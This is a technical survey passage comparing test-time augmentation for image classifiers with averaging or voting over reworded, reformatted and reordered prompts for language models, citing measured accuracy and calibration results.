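Recomputing the normalisation statistics is a better first choice than averaging when an ordinary classifier receives many images with the same damage. On the standard ResNet-50, recomputing them lowered the corruption error by 15.1 points with one prediction per image, while averaging over 64 copies raised it by 1.2 points. Averaging is the safer option when images arrive singly or have little in common, or when the user can't change the model. Any adaptation method should have to beat an average over well-chosen copies.

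## The same idea applied to prompts for language models

Small changes to a question can change a language model's answer even when the meaning stays the same. A user can therefore ask the question in several forms and combine the answers, much as test-time augmentation combines predictions on altered copies of an image. Changing the wording, layout or order of the answer options corresponds to flipping or cropping the image. The table lists the main parallels and the state of the evidence for language models.

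| Images | Language models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Combining predictions on flips and crops can raise accuracy | Combining answers to reworded, reformatted or reordered questions can too | Tested |
| Each further copy adds less | Each further version of the question adds less | Tested |
| Errors on every copy survive averaging | Errors on every version survive too | Tested for option order |
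| Stronger networks tend to gain less | Stronger models gain less | Tested on one model family |
| Copies that change the correct label do harm | Versions that change the meaning do harm | Partly tested |
| Averaging over a whole group removes all dependence on the transformation | Averaging over every option order does too | Proved, but paraphrases have no equivalent |
| Users can average any classifier's outputs | Users can average free-text answers word by word | Mostly suggested |

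### CLIP's averaged class descriptions

The analogy is closest in CLIP, the image classifier from the previous section. Its class descriptions come from a template such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that this template raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare class name, and that averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5 points. The gain from averaging is larger than crops and flips usually give, and it requires almost no extra computation per image.

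CLIP averages the features of the descriptions, as *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) explains. This is nearly the same as averaging logits. Let f be the image's features and t_{k,c} the features of template k filled in with class c. CLIP's logits are proportional to the products f · t_{k,c}, and

f · [(1/K) Σ_k t_{k,c}] = (1/K) Σ_k (f · t_{k,c})

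The two methods differ only because CLIP rescales each averaged description to a standard length.

Template averaging still helps newer vision-language models. In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025), it beat every individual template on one of these models. Weighting the templates separately for each image adds little. *AutoCLIP* (2023) reports an average gain of 0.40 points over equal weights with CLIP's own templates.

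The analogy isn't exact even here, since the templates vary the class descriptions and leave the test image alone.

### How much the form of a question matters

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only formatting details in prompts, such as punctuation and spacing, and found accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points with LLaMA-2-13B. A format that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another.

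Larger models have since become much less sensitive to prompt format. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between the best and worst format on ten tasks. The gap averaged 16 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 3.2 for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3. On some tasks, the two large models still varied by 8 to 10 points.

Other studies mostly agree. Xie, Liang and colleagues, in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, compared 132,000 prompt variants and found that higher average performance goes with lower variance. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that chat-tuned models are less sensitive than their base models, and that adding one worked example to the prompt reduces sensitivity a lot. *Promptception* (2025) reports a counterexample, in which GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more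 sensitive than mid-sized open models on questions about images.

Part of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the scoring method. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the same questions with 12 prompt templates. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates when scoring used the probabilities of the listed options, but only 0.5 points when another language model judged the written answers. If rigid scoring causes the variation, fixing the scoring is a better remedy than averaging over prompts.

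The total number of correct answers can stay steady across templates while correctness on individual questions changes. Human graders found that correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions Hua and colleagues sampled and varied for the other 27%. Combining answers can help or hurt only on the questions that varied. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) attributes 54% of the variation on individual examples to the interaction between wording and example, and reports that one template is rarely best for all examples. That favours combining templates over searching for the best one.

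### Averaging over option orders

Suppose a user asks a model a multiple-choice question about the capital of Australia, and the model tends to favour whichever option comes first. The user asks the question three times, rotating the three options so that each comes first once. The probabilities below are invented.

| Options shown as A, B, C | A | B | C | Canberra | Melbourne | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
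| Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Canberra, Melbourne, Sydney | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Melbourne, Sydney, Canberra | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.35 |

With the answer options in the first order, the model wrongly answers Sydney. The user has to map each letter's probability back to its city before averaging, just as a flipped segmentation mask has to be flipped back. Averaging by city correctly favours Canberra, while averaging by letter favours "A", which stood for a different city each time.

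Rotation gives every option each position once. If the logit for option o at position i were simply s_o + b_i, where b_i is the model's preference for that position, averaging the logits over all K rotations would give

s_o + (1/K) Σ_i b_i

The second term is the same for every option, so the position preference would cancel completely. The next results show that real models are less simple. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) averaged log-probabilities over all rotations on five sets of questions with 3 to 20 options. They also shuffled the options of each question once and counted how many answers changed. All figures are percentages.

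| | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, rotations | Answers changed, one order | Answers changed, rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 66.8 | 22.8 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 73.0 | 73.8 | 14.4 | 7.1 |
| Jev 1.13 | 80.6 | 81.5 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| Mercury Decide | 76.7 | 78.4 | 9.8 | 5.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 75.4 | 77.2 | 13.2 | 6.6 |

Averaging raised accuracy by 0.8 to 3.3 points and roughly halved the number of changed answers. Some answers still change because rotating three options produces only three of the six possible orders. Shuffling the options can produce one of the other three orders, and the average is then taken over different prompts.

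Averaging over all K! orders of K answer options would make the answer independent of their order, because the orders form a group. Four options have 24 orders, but ten have 3,628,800. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) uses rotations to reduce the number of predictions from K! to K.

Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, tested random orders instead, on models that return probabilities for a list of options without writing text. Their own 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 67.9% accuracy over seven datasets with one order. Averaging over two, four and eight orders raised this to 68.3%, 68.5% and 68.7%. The added gains diminish roughly as the earlier variance formula predicts.

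The averages also became steadier. The share of questions answered correctly in every tested order was 10.4 points below the average accuracy with one order, and 3.5 points below it with eight. The researchers also tried correcting each position's bias with one fixed adjustment, which barely helped or made the results worse. They infer that the effect of order depends mostly on the question, which would also explain why rotations don't remove it.

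Changing the model can work better than averaging. When Liu and colleagues trained a version in which the options can't influence one another's features, its answers no longer depended on their order. It made only one prediction per question, and its average accuracy was again 67.9%.

#### Voting and reasoning

Many commercial models return only an answer, so users have to combine the answers by vote. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) took a majority vote over all rotations of each of 1,140 questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 school and university subjects. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

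| | One order | Vote over rotations | One order, with reasoning | Vote over rotations, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 | 82.1 | 89.1 | 89.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 85.4 | 86.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 | 75.2 | 75.3 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1 | 61.9 | 65.6 | 70.7 |

Asking the models to reason in writing before answering helped all four more than voting did, although the difference was negligible for Qwen. Reasoning takes one request instead of four, though a longer one. Voting as well added another 3 to 5 points for three of the models. With one order and no reasoning, 35 of Haiku's replies contained no usable answer and counted as wrong. A vote can draw on the other three replies, so Haiku's smaller gain from voting without reasoning may have nothing to do with option order.

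### Combining templates and paraphrases

Averaging predictions over prompt formats has had mixed results. *Mind Your Format* (2024) reports that averaging over five templates raised accuracy for every model tested and usually made it less dependent on the choice of template. With fewer templates, one poor choice could lower accuracy. Seleznyov and colleagues found that averaging probabilities lowered the accuracy of eight small open models, which they attribute to one format that sometimes performed badly.

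They then tried majority voting on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. It narrowed the gap between formats from 3.2 to 1.8 points and from 4.5 to 2.8, but raised accuracy by only 0.1 points. The researchers think voting avoided the earlier loss because it is resistant to outliers. That is plausible, but they also changed the models, and the larger models may not have had a format that performed as badly.

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) test the analogy most directly in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*. They used 400 questions from each of six benchmarks and took majority votes over two, four or six answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, using separate questions to choose the number of answers. One method had the model paraphrase the question, another added random typing errors, and a third sampled several answers to the unchanged question.

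| | Gain over one answer (points) | Questions on which the answers disagreed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 1.8 | 27.4 |
| Typing errors | 1.2 | 37.8 |
| Unchanged question, sampled repeatedly | 0.9 | 22.8 |

Typing errors produced the most disagreement but a smaller gain than paraphrases. As with images, disagreement helps only if it doesn't add too many mistakes. Altering both the question and an accompanying image lowered accuracy from 66.1% to 65.1%, although altering either one alone raised it.

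Stronger models gained less from paraphrases. On a multilingual version of MMLU, paraphrases added 2.75 points for Haiku, 2.00 for the larger Sonnet and 0.25 for Opus, the largest. Opus's gain is a single question out of 400. Haiku reached 82.5% with paraphrases, while Sonnet reached 85.5% with a single answer, so moving to a larger model helped more than paraphrasing here, as it often does for image classifiers.

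#### Repeated sampling of one prompt

The third method in the table is self-consistency, from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The model writes several chains of reasoning for the same prompt, with some randomness in its choice of words, and the method takes the most common final answer. An ordinary image classifier has no equivalent, since it always gives the same output for the same image.

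A simple model shows how the two methods differ. Suppose the error in an answer has three independent parts: one that every wording shares, with variance a; one specific to the wording, with variance b; and one specific to the sample, with variance c. Spreading N samples evenly over K wordings gives the average a variance of

a + b/K + c/N

The variance of a language model's answers can be split into a, which is shared by all wordings of a prompt, b, which comes from the choice of wording, and c, which comes from random sampling. If a = 0.02 and b = c = 0.01, the average of six samples of one wording has a variance of about 0.032, and the average of one sample from each of six wordings has a variance of about 0.023. More samples of a single wording can't reduce b, and neither method reduces a. *Paraphrase and Solve* (2024) divides a fixed number of samples among several paraphrases of a mathematics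 problem.

Kozodoi and colleagues' results fit this model, since their paraphrasing method also used random sampling and gained about twice as much. The advantage of paraphrasing may depend on the number of samples. On a set of mathematics problems, paraphrasing peaked at five answers, while repeated sampling kept improving and had nearly caught up at ten.

### Altered text for ordinary classifiers

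Test-time augmentation also works on text classifiers that return class probabilities, using the same method as for images. In *Improved Text Classification via Test-Time Augmentation*, Lu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022) used a ready-made classifier that labels online comments as toxic or not with 92.3% accuracy. They altered random words or characters in each comment, then averaged the logits for the original and its altered versions.

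- One altered version: no significant gain with any of the edits.
- Four versions from one kind of word edit: gains of 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points for all nine edits.
- Sixteen versions from four kinds of word edit: gains of 0.8 to 1.0 points.
- Character edits: no consistent gain in any arrangement.

Each word edit lowered accuracy when the classifier was given only the altered comment, but averaging the predictions for four altered versions and the original was more accurate than using the original alone. The researchers suggest that averaging helped because it cancelled more of the edits' harm than of their benefit. When an edit corrected a prediction, the other altered versions tended to agree, with an average overlap of 0.51, but when an edit made a prediction wrong, the overlap was only 0.23. Character edits probably fail because they can turn a word into a different one or into nonsense.

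*Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) describes a method that uses a language model to rewrite each test text, then combines an unchanged classifier's predictions on the original and rewritten versions.

### Confidence from several prompts

Disagreement between a language model's answers to different versions of a prompt can indicate uncertainty, as can disagreement between a classifier's predictions on augmented copies of an image. *Just rephrase it!* (Yang and Chen, 2024) asks a closed model rephrased versions of a question and uses the similarity of its answers as a measure of its confidence. The paper reports much better calibration than its baseline.

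Rewording a prompt seems to improve calibration more reliably than resampling does. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), sampling over paraphrases improved calibration without lowering accuracy. Repeated sampling of one wording made calibration worse, and making the sampling more random improved calibration but lowered accuracy. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reports that adding more paraphrases of the candidate answers generally improved calibration. Paraphrasing and the paper's other methods together reduced expected calibration error from 0.067 to 0.032 on one set of reading questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), combining predictions over 20 rephrased instructions also lowered calibration error in models that control robots from written instructions.

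These methods do not expose an error that the model repeats in every version of a prompt. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) groups multiple-choice questions by whether a model's most common answer changed with the option order. On questions where the model gave the same wrong answer in every order, only 4% to 7% of its sampled answers were right, but its confidence was between 0.65 and 0.89. Voting across the orders would keep these wrong answers and make them look unanimous.

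### Where the analogy breaks down

Paraphrases don't form a group as mirror flips do. Paraphrasing a sentence twice seldom restores the original, and each step can shift the meaning slightly. There is also no complete list of paraphrases to average over. The guarantees for groups therefore don't apply, and the result of a vote over paraphrases can still change if the user words the prompt differently.

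Checking that the meaning is unchanged is also harder than with images. A user can look at a few flipped photographs once and approve flips for the whole dataset. A paraphrasing model writes new sentences for every question, and any of them might drop a "not" or narrow a term. *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing* (2023) shows that such mistakes matter. Combining answers to paraphrased questions about facts improved the accuracy of three of the seven models and lowered that of the other four. One of those four improved once the researchers controlled for the quality of the paraphrases. The researchers also note that some relations, such as one thing following another, are hard to paraphrase automatically.

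Even reordering the options can alter a question. In Hanna and Feng's sample, 78 of the 1,140 questions had an option such as "all of the above". That option was the correct answer to 41 of them, and it came last in 37 of those 41. Rotating the list moves it above some or all of the options it refers to, much as mirroring an image turns a "b" into a "d". Question writers also don't order options randomly, so reordered questions follow a different distribution from the originals. It is reasonable to infer that these changes harm accuracy, but the effect isn't measured here.

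Finally, free-text answers have no natural average. Two summaries can both be good without sharing a sentence, so voting needs a rule for deciding when answers are equivalent. A program with access to the model's probabilities can instead average them one word at a time, as *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) describes:

P(next word) = (1/K) Σ_k P(next word | prompt k, answer so far)

The model then continues the same answer from all K prompts. The survey found little work on this for text generation, though the previous section mentions a later example, a study of small vision-language models.
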